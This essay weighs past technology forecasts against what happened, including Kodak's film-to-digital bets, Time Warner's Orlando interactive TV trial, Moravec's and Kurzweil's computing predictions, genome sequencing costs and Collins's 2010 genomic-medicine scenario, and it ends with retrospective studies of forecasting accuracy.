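Kodak announced Photo CD in 1990 and introduced it in 1992. Customers still took photographs on film, and a photofinisher scanned the pictures onto a compact disc for viewing on a television or a computer. Chief executive Kay Whitmore presented it to shareholders as proof that Kodak could lead the world in imaging. In 1993 a trade writer saw it as a sure sign that computers would absorb photography. The writer was right about computers, but few families adopted Photo CD, which did better with publishers and other professionals.

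Kodak released the Advantix system in 1996, after spending more than $500 million to develop and launch it. One version let people preview a shot digitally and choose how many prints they wanted, but it still recorded the picture on film. The system failed commercially, and Kodak wrote off almost the whole cost.

Both products depended on the same scenario, in which people would use digital technology to view, edit and select their pictures but would still take them on film and keep them on paper. This was reasonable in 1990. Film was much sharper than any sensor an amateur could afford, and few homes had a computer that could display a photograph well. Photo CD also matched the timing in Kodak's 1978 forecast, which left film another decade or more. But a product designed for the transition from film to digital had value only while it lasted, and only if customers wanted a halfway stage.

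The more lasting mistake was about prints. Shih (2016), in *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline*, writes that management constantly tracked how fast digital media was replacing film but did not fully recognise what digital imaging would do to photo printing. Willy Shih ran Kodak's consumer digital business from 1997 to 2003, so he was close to the decisions and has a reason to defend them, but here he admits an error, and other evidence supports him. Polaroid also assumed that people would keep wanting prints. Its chief executive, Gary DiCamillo, said in 1997 that the digital world would require hard copy, and that without a consumable to sell "the business model falls apart".

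Kodak bet on prints again after Antonio Perez became chief executive in 2005 and took the company into inkjet printers. Industry forecasters predicted that people would print more and more of their digital pictures. Kodak charged about $50 more than its rivals for a printer and half as much for ink, to attract households that printed a lot. People did take far more photographs, but they looked at most of them on screens. Kodak filed for bankruptcy protection in 2012 and left the printer business.

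Kodak had the largest share of US digital camera sales in 2004 and 2005. Then phones with built-in cameras destroyed the market for separate ones. In 1976, Sasson had foreseen what digital cameras would do, down to sending pictures over communication lines. But Kodak had not planned for the camera to become one part of a device that people bought for other reasons, or for pictures to cost nothing to take, send or look at.

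Even a perfect forecast would have left Kodak with a hard business decision. Film was so difficult to make that only Fujifilm and Agfa-Gevaert could seriously compete. Machines coated wide rolls of plastic with up to 24 layers of chemicals, at 300 feet a minute, in the dark. Digital cameras were modular, so a good engineer could buy the parts and put one together. By the end of 1998, more than 70 firms had entered the market, with over 250 models. Kodak's managers correctly suspected that this would mean thin profits. Kodak also could not shrink its film business gradually. Shih recalls one type of film whose sales for a year fell below a single production batch.

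*How Kodak Failed* gives management much less credit, arguing that Kodak had a decade's warning and used digital technology mainly to prop up film. Vinokurova and Kapoor's records are evidence against the broader version of that charge, since they show that Kodak released dozens of digital products, many of them before customers wanted them, and lost money doing so. It is harder to say whether another strategy would have worked. Fujifilm used its skills in chemistry to make medicines and cosmetics, and fared much better in the transition. Kodak had tried something similar in 1988, when it bought the drug company Sterling for $5.1 billion, but it later sold Sterling in pieces for about half that price.

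None of this should count against Barabba, who left Kodak in 1985. In his study, he estimated when digital photography would threaten film, and his estimate was useful and somewhat cautious. He did not choose Photo CD or Advantix, and it would have been remarkable for anyone in 1981 to list the mobile phone among film's competitors.

### Interactive television in Orlando

Cable companies in the early 1990s expected digital technology to make television two-way. Warner had already offered a two-way service, Qube, in Columbus, Ohio, from 1977 to 1984. Viewers could press buttons to order films and answer questions on air. Digital compression seemed to remove the main limit on such services, cable capacity. In December 1992 John Malone, head of the largest US cable company, Tele-Communications Inc., announced that compression would make 500 channels possible. The trend forecast behind these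 plans was that storing, sending and decoding digital video would soon be cheap enough for ordinary homes.

Time Warner built the most ambitious scenario on that trend. In January 1993 it announced the Full Service Network, to be tried in the suburbs of Orlando, Florida. Households would choose a film from a central library, start it at once, and pause or rewind it as they liked. They would also shop, play games and get news on the television. Time Warner would own the cable, the central computers and many of the films, decide which services were available, and collect a fee or commission on what people bought.

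The opening slipped from early 1994 to December of that year, and the network eventually served about 4,000 homes. Customers could order a film and pause it, but each home needed a set-top box with electronics from Silicon Graphics, a maker of high-end workstations. Press estimates put the cost at several thousand dollars a home, more than a good personal computer. If a box cost $4,000 and a film $4, a household would have had to rent 1,000 films to pay for the box, even if Time Warner had kept the whole fee. In May 1997 the company announced that it would close the network by the end of the year. Telephone companies such as Bell Atlantic and US West ran trials in the same period that did not grow into national services either.

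Time Warner was right to count on equipment prices falling. If a box cost $5,000 in 1994 and the price halved every two years, it would have cost about $310 in 2002, roughly when American cable companies, including Time Warner's, were making video on demand an ordinary part of digital cable. A forecast of this trend would have earned a good grade if it had allowed about eight years rather than two or three.

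By then households were buying personal computers for work, school and email and connecting them to the internet, where no cable company chose the services. Netflix was founded in 1997, the year Time Warner gave up on its Orlando network. It first mailed DVDs to customers, then began streaming films in 2007. YouTube opened in 2005 and let anyone publish a video. The Orlando network had made no provision for this because it treated households only as customers. People first watched these services mostly on computers, then on phones, and later on television sets again.

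Time Warner had therefore foreseen the main function, watching a chosen film at a chosen time, as well as shopping from home. It was wrong about the device for a decade or more, and for longer about who would run the service and collect the money. A grader who looked only at how people watch films at home today might still mark the forecast correct, because they do sit in front of a television and pick films from a central library.

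Time Warner had a strong case for its choice in 1993. Compressed video of roughly VHS quality needed some 1.5 million bits per second. The telephone modems that were becoming common in homes carried 28,800 at best, about a fiftieth of that. Few people had seen the web, and it could not have delivered a film to anyone's house. Cable was the only wire into most American homes that had enough capacity. Testing the linking claim on 4,000 homes before building for millions was also sensible, and the test made the costs clear.

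In 1990 the writer George Gilder had already argued that computers linked by optical fibre would replace the television set, and that viewers would choose from countless sources instead of a few networks. He predicted the configuration much more accurately than the cable companies did, but he expected broadcast television to collapse far sooner than it did. Time Warner was better placed than almost anyone to profit from the change he described. By 1996 it was selling internet access over its cables under the name Road Runner, and its customers later used those connections to watch films from Netflix.

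## Computing power, gene sequencing and the futures drawn from them, 1988–2020

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, extended the fall in computing costs over about forty years, much longer than the few years for which Time Warner needed set-top box prices to fall. In *Mind Children* (1988), he estimated when an affordable computer would do as much processing as a human brain. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor known for his reading machine for the blind, projected faster progress in computing in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He also described daily life in 2009 and 2019 in enough detail for others to grade his predictions.

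### Moravec's curve and his robots

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec first estimated how much computing a brain does. He started from the retina, which detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. His robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching a retina would take 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second.

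Moravec checked this estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer. The two estimates agree if Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Moravec found that plausible, but nobody has measured that fraction.

Moravec had already changed his estimate of the brain's computing power twice. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that he began in 1974 with one trillion operations per second, used 10 trillion in the 1988 book, and moved to 100 trillion a decade later. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, this 100-fold increase delays reaching the target by only ten years.

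The trend forecasts were largely accurate. In 1988 Moravec expected a $10,000 computer to perform 10 trillion operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. By 2017 a $700 graphics card could do it. In 1998 he expected 100 trillion for about $1,000 in the 2020s, and a card launched in 2022 performed 83 trillion for $1,599, or roughly $890 in 1998 prices. These cards do many simple calculations in parallel, whereas Moravec counted instructions on a general-purpose computer. An ordinary processor costing under $1,000 in 2020 performed fewer than 1 trillion instructions per second, less than a hundredth of his 1998 forecast. The graphics card seems the fairer comparison, because the neural networks behind modern machine vision and language consist mostly of simple calculations that can run in parallel.

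Moravec's caution about the rate helped his forecast. In 1999 he wrote that computing power for a given price had been doubling every year, and that a typical PC had to become a million times more powerful to match a brain. That is 20 doublings, which would take 20 years at that pace. He allowed 30 or 40 years, or one doubling every 18 to 24 months.

In *Rise of the Robots*, written in 1999, Moravec expected small vacuuming robots to come first. He thought person-sized "universal robots" would follow, perhaps by 2010, and would dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. They would have 5,000 MIPS of computing power, which he equated roughly with the brainpower of a lizard. By 2040, he expected a robot to have the intellect of a human.

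iRobot soon launched a robot vacuum cleaner like the one Moravec had imagined, low enough to fit under furniture. The Roomba came out in 2002 and cost about $200 instead of the $1,000 he expected. He had also thought such a machine would learn its way around the home, but the early Roombas bumped into things and changed direction.

The universal robot did not appear, although the computing power for it arrived on time. Ordinary desktop computers in 2010 ran at tens of thousands of MIPS, but no company sold a robot that could do general housework with them. The claim linking computing power to this use clearly failed, because robots still lacked dependable hands and programs that could cope with clutter. Moravec knew that computing power was not the only obstacle. He described industrial robots that worked well but lost customers because every change of route required a specialist.

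Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012, found a cheaper way to use robots in warehouses. It put coded stickers on the floor and had simple robots carry whole shelves to human workers. Because Kiva changed the building to suit the robots, they did not need to be able to navigate an unfamiliar room.

### Kurzweil's steeper curve

Kurzweil estimated that the brain has about 100 trillion connections, each making 200 calculations a second, for a total of 20 million billion calculations per second. This was 200 times Moravec's figure. He predicted that a $4,000 device (in 1999 dollars) would have that power by 2019, according to Future and Cosmos' *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), a hostile blog post that quotes the book with page numbers.

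The blog compares Kurzweil's forecast with an Apple computer that cost over $10,000 and performed 11 trillion operations per second. That is a poor choice because graphics cards offered far more computing power for the money. After inflation, Kurzweil's $4,000 was worth about $6,100 in 2019, enough for a PC with four high-end cards and 54 trillion operations per second. The forecast was still about 370 times too high, or nearly 50 times if the cards' faster but less precise arithmetic for neural networks is counted.

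The shortfall came from a fairly small difference in the growth rate. A high-end desktop computer in 1999 ran at about a billion instructions per second, so Kurzweil's figure required a 20-million-fold gain in 20 years, or a doubling every ten months. The PC with four graphics cards was about 54,000 times faster than the 1999 desktop, which is a doubling every 15 months. Kurzweil held that the growth rate was increasing, which he called the law of accelerating returns. Moravec saw the same acceleration in the 1990s data but did not rely on it.

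Kurzweil's supercomputer forecast for 2009 was about eleven times too high, but only three years early. He expected a top machine to reach 20 petaflops (20 million billion operations per second) by then. The fastest that year managed about 1.8, and IBM's 20-petaflop Sequoia started work in 2012. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) called this a miss of a few years and quoted a critic who called it "wildly, laughably wrong".

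### The end of rising clock speeds

In the same essay, Kurzweil wrote that under Moore's law the number of components doubles every two years, and that the components run faster because they are smaller. The claim about speed was six years out of date by then, although the number of components was still growing.

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it performs per second. Intel's first Pentium ran at up to 66 megahertz in 1993, and a Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz (GHz) in late 2004, a doubling every two years. At that rate, clock speeds would have reached nearly 1,000 GHz by 2020. Apple's M1 chip, released that year, ran at 3.2 GHz. But it had 16 billion transistors, compared with 125 million in the Pentium 4, so the number of transistors had doubled about every 27 months.

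Heat explains the difference. The power that a switching transistor uses is roughly

P = a·C·V²·f

Here a is the share of the time the transistor switches, C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores at a given voltage), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the effect of shrinking a transistor's dimensions and voltage together. If both fall by a factor of 1.4, C also falls by 1.4 and f can rise by 1.4, so each transistor uses half the power. Twice as many fit in the same area, so the chip gets no hotter.

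This stopped working in the early 2000s because engineers could not keep lowering the voltage. Transistors designed for a very low voltage leak current even when they are off, and the leakage rises steeply as the voltage falls. At a fixed voltage, a smaller and faster transistor uses as much power as the old one, so twice as many in the same area produce twice the heat. Intel gave up its plan for a 4 GHz Pentium 4 in October 2004.

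In December 2000 Intel announced an experimental transistor that it said would allow processors with 400 million transistors, running at 10 GHz, within five to ten years. In 2010 the company sold a processor with 1.17 billion transistors, nearly three times the number forecast, but it ran at 3.3 GHz, about a third of the forecast speed.

Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. Power rises roughly with the cube of a core's speed, because a higher speed usually needs a higher voltage. Two cores running at 80% speed therefore use about as much power as one at full speed (2 × 0.8³ = 1.02) and can do up to 1.6 times the work.

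The gain from extra cores depends on how much of the work can be divided among them. If a share s of a program has to run in sequence, n cores speed it up by a factor of 1/(s + (1 − s)/n). When that share is 20%, eight cores make the program only 3.3 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than five times as fast. Graphics and neural network work divides very well, but much ordinary software does not, so its owners stopped getting a large automatic speedup with each new computer.

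In 1998 Moravec listed heat among engineers' worries about chips, and he expected new designs to overcome these problems as they had before. The new designs did so for the number of transistors but not for speed. Kurzweil's law always allowed one technology to take over from another, and chips with many cores fit that description. But a forecaster who used the general trend to predict the speed of a single processor would have been wrong within five years.

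### Daily life in 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil wrote in 2010 that prices and capacities were predictable, while the success of particular projects, companies or technical standards was not. This is close to the distinction between trend and scenario claims. However, he did not call habits and institutions unpredictable, and his book contains well over a hundred forecasts about them.

Ray Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would mostly use portable computers and wear a dozen small ones, networked around the body. They would speak to foreigners through translating telephones. Software would do most of the teaching, while teachers looked after motivation and social life. By 2019, he expected computers to be largely invisible. People would meet through three-dimensional displays in their glasses or contact lenses and be able to touch each other at a distance. Most business transactions would involve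 a simulated person.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, organised two assessments of these forecasts. He divided the text of the forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements. According to *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*, his account of the method, nine volunteers took the statements in random order and made 531 judgements, rating each statement "true", "weakly true", "cannot decide", "weakly false" or "false". One volunteer judged all 172 statements and another only ten. A second group, on the volunteering site Youtopia, made 204 judgements but could choose which statements to judge. Armstrong reports both groups' results in *Assessing Kurzweil: the results* (2013).

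For the 2019 predictions, he used 105 statements and the same scale. Thirty-four volunteers made 3,078 judgements, and 24 of the volunteers judged every statement. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the shares, which add up to 101% because of rounding.

| | 2009, main group | 2009, Youtopia | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements | 531 | 204 | 3,078 |
| True or weakly true | 42% | 30% | 24% |
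| False or weakly false | 46% | 57% | 67% |
| Cannot decide | 12% | 13% | 10% |

Just over half of the judgements for 2019 were plain "false". The longer forecast was clearly worse, though the comparison is not quite fair. Armstrong counted the 2009 predictions as correct if they were true by 2011. For the second round, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, he allowed no extra time and told volunteers to ignore the effects of COVID-19. Remote teaching and remote meetings therefore counted as misses, although many people began using them a few months later. The 12-point difference between the two groups for 2009 also suggests how much the results depend on who does the grading.

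The 2019 volunteers agreed unanimously on only five statements, all about virtual presence or artificial touch, and marked every one false. The best-scoring statement was that a human underclass would still be an issue. Next came the forecast that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption while databases somewhere recorded almost everything they did, which was a good prediction to make in 1999.

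Armstrong considered even 30% much better than chance for predictions this specific, and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. It is hard to be more exact without a baseline, and nobody asked other people in 1999 to forecast the same things. Some predictions were also much easier than others, such as the one that local roads would remain mostly conventional.

### Two grades for one book

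Kurzweil rated 127 of his 147 predictions for 2009 (86%) as correct or "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and three as wrong. Armstrong's main group of assessors gave him 42%.

Kurzweil's leniency about dates explains little of the gap. He used "essentially correct" for 12 predictions he expected to come true within a year or a few years. Without them, his score is still 78%, and Armstrong also allowed two extra years.

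The two graders' results differed mainly because they read words such as "common" and "computer" differently. Armstrong told his volunteers to ask what a reader in 1999 would have understood, and to give no credit for ambiguity. Kurzweil looked for a reading that fitted the facts. He marked his prediction of displays that project images onto the eye as correct because a few such products existed. He also marked translating telephones as commonly used because of phone apps released in the last months of 2009. He had predicted a dozen computers on and around each person, including in clothing and jewellery. To get close to that number, he counted the printer on the desk and said that chips with several cores, which manufacturers had adopted as clock speeds stopped rising, contained several computers each.

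Some of his readings were reasonable. A smartphone is a personal computer, even if it isn't marketed as one, so volunteers who insisted on a keyboard and a separate screen would have been too strict. They may also have missed very recent products.

In 2005, Ray Kurzweil told an audience that computers would disappear by 2010, becoming so small that they would be embedded in clothing and surroundings. The journalist John Rennie argued in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010) that if smartphones and tablets are enough to make that forecast true, it was already true when Kurzweil made it, because people could buy both in 2005. A forecast should not be counted as a success under a reading that made it true on the day it was made.

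A forecaster's score also depends on how the predictions are counted. Kurzweil first counted 108 in the book and marked 102 of them (94%) correct or essentially correct. He later counted 147, and Armstrong's 172 came from the same book. One reader of Armstrong's results gave the example of four statements, three of which depend on the first. If the first is wrong, one grader may record one miss and another may record four. Successes can be overcounted in the same way, since a forecaster can restate one correct prediction about cheaper chips as many separate predictions. In *Futurist predictions*, the programmer Dan Luu graded several futurists and found that those who applied one big idea to everything mostly did badly, even when the idea was correct.

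### Predictions that arrived late

Several of the 2019 predictions look better in 2026 because of AI. Future and Cosmos marked the prediction about software teachers as false because nobody could download an app and discuss history with it as with a human teacher. Anyone with a phone can do that now. But the full prediction, that most learning would happen this way and that people would rarely use paper books, is still wrong.

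Kurzweil also wrote that people would be beginning to have relationships with automated personalities, as companions, teachers, carers and lovers. According to the blog, this wasn't happening. That was harsh even for 2019, because Kurzweil had written only "beginning" and Replika, a chatbot that people used as a friend or partner, had launched in 2017. Such relationships have since become common enough that Digital Watch's *Most transformative decade begins as Kurzweil's AI vision unfolds* credits him with predicting them, along with live translation.

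Other predictions by Kurzweil have come closer to reality without coming true. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but he expected automated driving systems on most roads. Many people talk to their computers, though most still type and tap. His prediction about virtual reality is hardly any closer, since headsets remain a niche product and nobody sells convincing artificial touch.

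A reader of Armstrong's 2009 results wrote in 2020 that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software. Speech recognition, live captions and translation apps had become good only in the previous few years, and the reader doubted that anyone in 1999 could have predicted them by extending trends in the language software of the time. On that view, Kurzweil's general confidence in computing power led him to better forecasts than a close study of translation programs would have.

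He was still wrong about important parts of the path to these products. He expected progress to come from brain scanning, neural networks and genetic algorithms, which improve programs by imitating evolution, but only neural networks mattered much. He also expected that people could buy a device with brain-scale computing power. The AI teachers and companions of 2026 mostly run in data centres, and their users pay by subscription or not at all, an arrangement closer to the computer utility of the 1960s.

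Moravec had misjudged the economics in a similar way. In 1998 he asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of real people were available for less. He concluded that AI research would have to wait for cheap machines. But software is easy to copy, as he noted in the same paper when he described large factory computers that would train programs for many robots. AI companies now spend far more than $20 million to train a single model because millions of people can then use it.

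If Kurzweil was ten years early, most of his predictions for 2019 should be true in 2029. If everything takes twice as long as he thought, they should be true in 2039. So far the predictions have not shared a common delay, since people can now converse with machines but virtual touch has not arrived.

Ray Kurzweil's best-known forecast is that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation. He has bet $20,000 on it against the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, passed a version with five-minute conversations. Judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. The bet requires two-hour interviews, which make the test harder, but the date no longer looks reckless.

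### The price of a genome

Kurzweil extended his law to medicine, which he believed had become an information technology once scientists could read the genome, a person's complete set of genetic instructions. He predicted that life expectancy would be over 100 in 2019, but in the United States it was about 79 that year. He also wrote that the cost of reading each unit of DNA had halved every year since 1990, a decline he called "perfectly exponential".

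The US National Human Genome Research Institute publishes what its sequencing centres spend to read one human genome. The cost fell about 138,000-fold between 2001 and 2020, halving every 13 months on average. That is close to Kurzweil's rate, but the fall was very uneven.

| Period | Cost at start | Cost at end | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 – October 2007 | $95 million | $7.1 million | 20 months |
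| October 2007 – October 2010 | $7.1 million | $29,000 | 4½ months |
| October 2010 – August 2020 | $29,000 | $690 | 22 months |

The sudden drop came when the centres switched to machines that read millions of short pieces of DNA at once. Over the nine years to October 2010, the cost fell about 3,300-fold, whereas halving every two years would have reduced it only 23-fold. The series covers producing the sequence but not interpreting it. In 2010 the geneticist Elaine Mardis wrote of a "$1,000 genome" with a "$100,000 analysis".

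Francis Collins, then the institute's director, gave a timetable in *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project*, a lecture printed in *The New England Journal of Medicine* (Collins 1999). He promised a working draft of at least 90% of the genome by the spring of 2000 and the full sequence by 2003. Scientists announced the draft in June 2000 and the finished sequence in April 2003. The timetable was excellent for a project of this size, though his estimate of 80,000 human genes was about four times too high.

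### Collins's patient in 2010

To show doctors what the sequence would mean for them, Collins imagined an appointment in 2010. John is 23, has high cholesterol and has smoked a pack a day for six years. His father died at 48, and that side of the family has a strong history of heart attacks. John takes 15 genetic tests for preventable diseases but declines ten for diseases with no known prevention. The results show that he has 2.5 times the average risk of coronary artery disease, four times the risk of colon cancer and six times the risk of lung cancer. His risks of prostate cancer and Alzheimer's disease are below average.

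| Collins's 2010 | Practice in 2010 | Practice by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A computer program takes John's family history | Such programs existed, but most doctors just asked a few questions | Patients often fill in an online form, but few clinics turn it into a risk estimate |
| His doctor orders 15 tests for the risk of common diseases | Companies such as 23andMe sold similar tests to the public, and few doctors ordered them | Doctors test for some rare, high-risk mutations, mainly in affected families, and seldom for common-disease risk |
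| A cheek swab gives results in a week | Saliva kits worked but usually took several weeks | Swabs and saliva kits are routine, with results in one to several weeks |
| Drugs matched to his genes reduce his heart risk to normal | Doctors prescribed statins on the basis of cholesterol, age and other ordinary risks | Mostly unchanged |
| His genes lead to a yearly colonoscopy from the age of 45 | Carriers of rare mutations started much earlier, and most other Americans at 50 | US guidelines tell everyone to begin screening at 45, with a colonoscopy every ten years as one option |
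| His results persuade him to stop smoking | Little evidence existed | Trials have found no such effect on average |

The forecast failed mainly because common gene variants predict common diseases much less well than Collins expected. John's lifetime risk of coronary artery disease was 70%, or 2.5 times the average, which implies an average risk of 28%. Most of the common variants researchers found over the next decade raised the risk of a disease by 10% to 40%. A variant that raised it by 20% would have moved John from 28% to about 34%, which would not have changed his doctor's advice.

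Collins had partly filled this gap by inventing three of the genes in the results, two for Alzheimer's disease and one for colon cancer, and he said in a note that they were hypothetical. He attributed the sixfold risk of lung cancer to a real gene, NAT2. But the best-established common variant for that disease is in a different part of the genome and raises the risk by only about a third per copy.

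Researchers later got closer to the forecast by adding up the weak effects of many variants. In 2018 Amit Khera and colleagues combined millions of variants and found that 8% of the people they studied had at least three times the heart disease risk of the rest. A heart result like John's was therefore possible for a minority of people, about eight years later than forecast. It still might not have changed his treatment, because his doctor already knew about his cholesterol, his smoking and his father's early death. The doctor could have prescribed a statin and urged John to stop smoking without a genetic test.

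An example in the same lecture should have made Collins more careful. Hereditary haemochromatosis, a build-up of iron in the body, affects about one in 300 people of northern European descent. A single mutation causes most cases, and regular blood removal prevents the damage. Many people with the mutation never become ill, so Collins advised more research before testing whole populations, even though the disease otherwise seemed ideal for genetic screening. If screening was not yet ready for the simplest case, eleven years was a short time to make it ready for diseases that involve many genes.

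They also needed trials showing that patients did better after a test. In a reply to the lecture, the Office of Genomics and Disease Prevention at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention called the scenario optimistic and warned of "little investment" in the studies that would supply the data. Later research did not confirm some early findings. Collins had cited a study in which men with one variant of the gene CETP benefited more from the statin pravastatin, but Matthijs Boekholdt and colleagues pooled data on more than 13,000 people in 2005 and found no such difference. John's recovery in the scenario depended on his test results providing a "teachable moment", but in 2016 Gareth Hollands and colleagues combined trials in which people learned their genetic risks and found no effect on smoking, diet or exercise.

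Insurers had little reason to pay for genetic tests without evidence that they improved patients' health. In 2009 Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, declined to cover a test for setting the dose of the blood thinner warfarin, except in clinical trials, because nobody had shown such a benefit. Two large trials in 2013 then gave conflicting results. Cheaper sequencing could not resolve Medicare's objection, which was about the test's benefit rather than its price.

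Collins worried most about whether doctors would be prepared. Family doctors would have to do most of this work, he wrote, and surveys showed that most of them had not had a single hour of genetics in their formal training. He also asked for legal protection against the misuse of genetic information. Congress largely provided that in 2008, when it barred health insurers and employers from discriminating on genetic grounds, but family doctors still had no test that would have helped John much.

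Collins moved the date more than once. In *Implications of the Human Genome Project for Medical Science*, Collins and McKusick (2001) expected genetic prediction of disease and drug response to reach mainstream medicine in "the next decade or so". In 2010, when he was head of the National Institutes of Health, Collins called the effects on clinical medicine modest, according to Scientific American's *Where's my genome sequence?*. He told HealthDay, for *Human Genome Turns 10* (2010), that most of the revolution was still 10 to 20 years away. In *Precision medicine's rosy predictions haven't come true*, Joyner and Paneth (2019) judged that the lecture's promises had still not been fulfilled.

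Cheap sequencing did change medicine, but mostly for other patients. Laboratories now read fragments of fetal DNA in a pregnant woman's blood to check for Down's syndrome, and they sequence tumours to help choose cancer drugs. They also find the causes of rare diseases in children whom doctors could not diagnose, and they tracked new variants of the virus during the COVID-19 pandemic. In most of these cases, a specialist or a public laboratory orders the test to answer a particular question. A healthy 23-year-old smoker who visits a family doctor today will probably have his cholesterol measured and be advised to quit, but he probably won't have his DNA sequenced.

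## What retrospective studies found, 1976–2022

Measuring how often forecasters get a trend right and a scenario wrong requires grading a whole collection of old forecasts, including the dull ones. Greenberger's computer utility, Kodak's Photo CD and Collins's patient can't show the frequency, because people remember such cases for the mismatch, while a forecast that came true in every part soon looks like common sense. Several researchers have graded whole collections since the 1970s. None sorted forecasts into trend claims and scenario claims, but some of their comparisons come close.

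### New machines and their effects

In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (1976), the historian George Wise compared predictions Americans made in those years with what happened afterwards. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about technical change.

That only roughly fits the cases from Greenberger to Collins. A prediction of technical change need not involve a measured quantity. Someone who wrote in 1910 that inventors would send moving pictures by wire was forecasting a technology without claiming a trend. Wise's rule was also generous, since it gave credit to predictions that were still only on their way to coming true after 36 to 86 years.

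General technical expertise helped only slightly at best, and expertise in the particular field did not help. Predicting that things would stay as they were was no safer than predicting change, so forecasters could not have done better simply by being cautious.

Forecasts of new markets, which are scenarios about what people will buy, seem to have done even worse. Steven Schnaars, a marketing professor, estimated in his 1989 book *Megamistakes* that fewer than a quarter of predicted growth markets ever appeared. *Back to the future again*, Woudhuysen's review of the book, adds that even successes such as the microwave oven and the fax machine took decades to reach a mass market.

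### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts with backgrounds in industry and academia to grade the list.

The experts rated each item 1 for a truly remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 for a good prediction that had come true, 3 for one that had not happened yet, 4 for one that was just wrong, and 5 for "What were they thinking?" Albright counted an item as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45% of the items met this standard, according to Muehlhauser (2016), *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. The best-rated items included pervasive business use of computers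 and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

Albright also divided the list into nine fields, including health, defence, materials and aerospace. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communications were correct, while no other field did better than about 50%. He attributes the difference to the steady trends of rising capability and falling cost that computing and communications already had in 1967. Cheaper components also make experiments cheaper, so more people can try new applications, which helps keep the trends going.

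This is good evidence that steady trends can support forecasts of uses as well as numbers. The forecast of "pervasive business use of computers" was a scenario claim, and it was right, but like Moore's remark about home computers, it didn't specify whether users would own the machines or rent time on a central one. Kahn and Wiener also didn't commit to one technology for cheap home and business communication, which they thought might use satellites, lasers or light pipes. They would probably have scored lower if they had named the supplier and the device, as Greenberger and Time Warner did.

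The 80% also comes from a single field. The economist John Kay, looking back at 1960s futurology, argued that electronics was an extraordinary sector that had misled people about how fast everything else was changing. With one outlier among nine fields, it is hard to tell whether the steady trend or some other feature of electronics made the difference. For example, new computer products seldom need the safety trials that new drugs do.

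Kahn and Wiener were far too confident about their list. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates that these innovations would arrive by 2000. Muehlhauser, who studied old forecasts for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, rejects a weaker reading of this claim because of their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1:5 and 5:1 are probabilities of 17% to 83%, so they should have given every item on the main list a chance above 83%.

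Kahn and Wiener were more careful about whole scenarios. Their "surprise-free" projections extend current trends into a picture of the world, and they warned that such a projection could be the most likely of a thousand possibilities and still have a chance well below 1%. Muehlhauser therefore does not count a failed projection of this kind as a bad forecast. But he thinks that if the book's projections as a whole matched the real year 2000 poorly, that would cast doubt on their usefulness.

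### Method and horizon

Kahn and Wiener relied largely on judgement. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only method and time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. Forecasts that drew on experts predicted the most events that actually happened, but quantitative methods were better at predicting when events would happen.

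Fye and colleagues did not test whether numbers are easier to forecast than uses, because a forecast's method does not determine its subject. A forecaster can predict use by extending a curve of the share of households with a telephone, and a panel of experts can guess a number, such as the speed of a future chip. Quantitative methods also need a series of past data, so they are available mainly for technologies that already exist and that somebody has been measuring. Those technologies may be easier to forecast by any method.

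That study used 310 verified forecasts. In 2012 its research team, at the consultancy Tauri Group, produced a larger version for the US Department of Defense. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and verified 1,055 of them. Six of the eight forecasting methods did better than a theoretical random guess. But the team could not build a model that predicted a forecast's accuracy from its attributes, so knowing a single forecast's method and time horizon helps little in judging its accuracy.

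*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) repeated the exercise for Open Philanthropy with forecasts made at least ten years ahead. The sample came from 16 documents, mostly by governments and international bodies, and covered economics, population, energy and the environment as well as technology. The statistical analysis included 423 of the 769 forecasts. Trend analysis was again more accurate than expert opinion, and economic forecasts were the least accurate. Accuracy did not change measurably as horizons lengthened beyond ten years.

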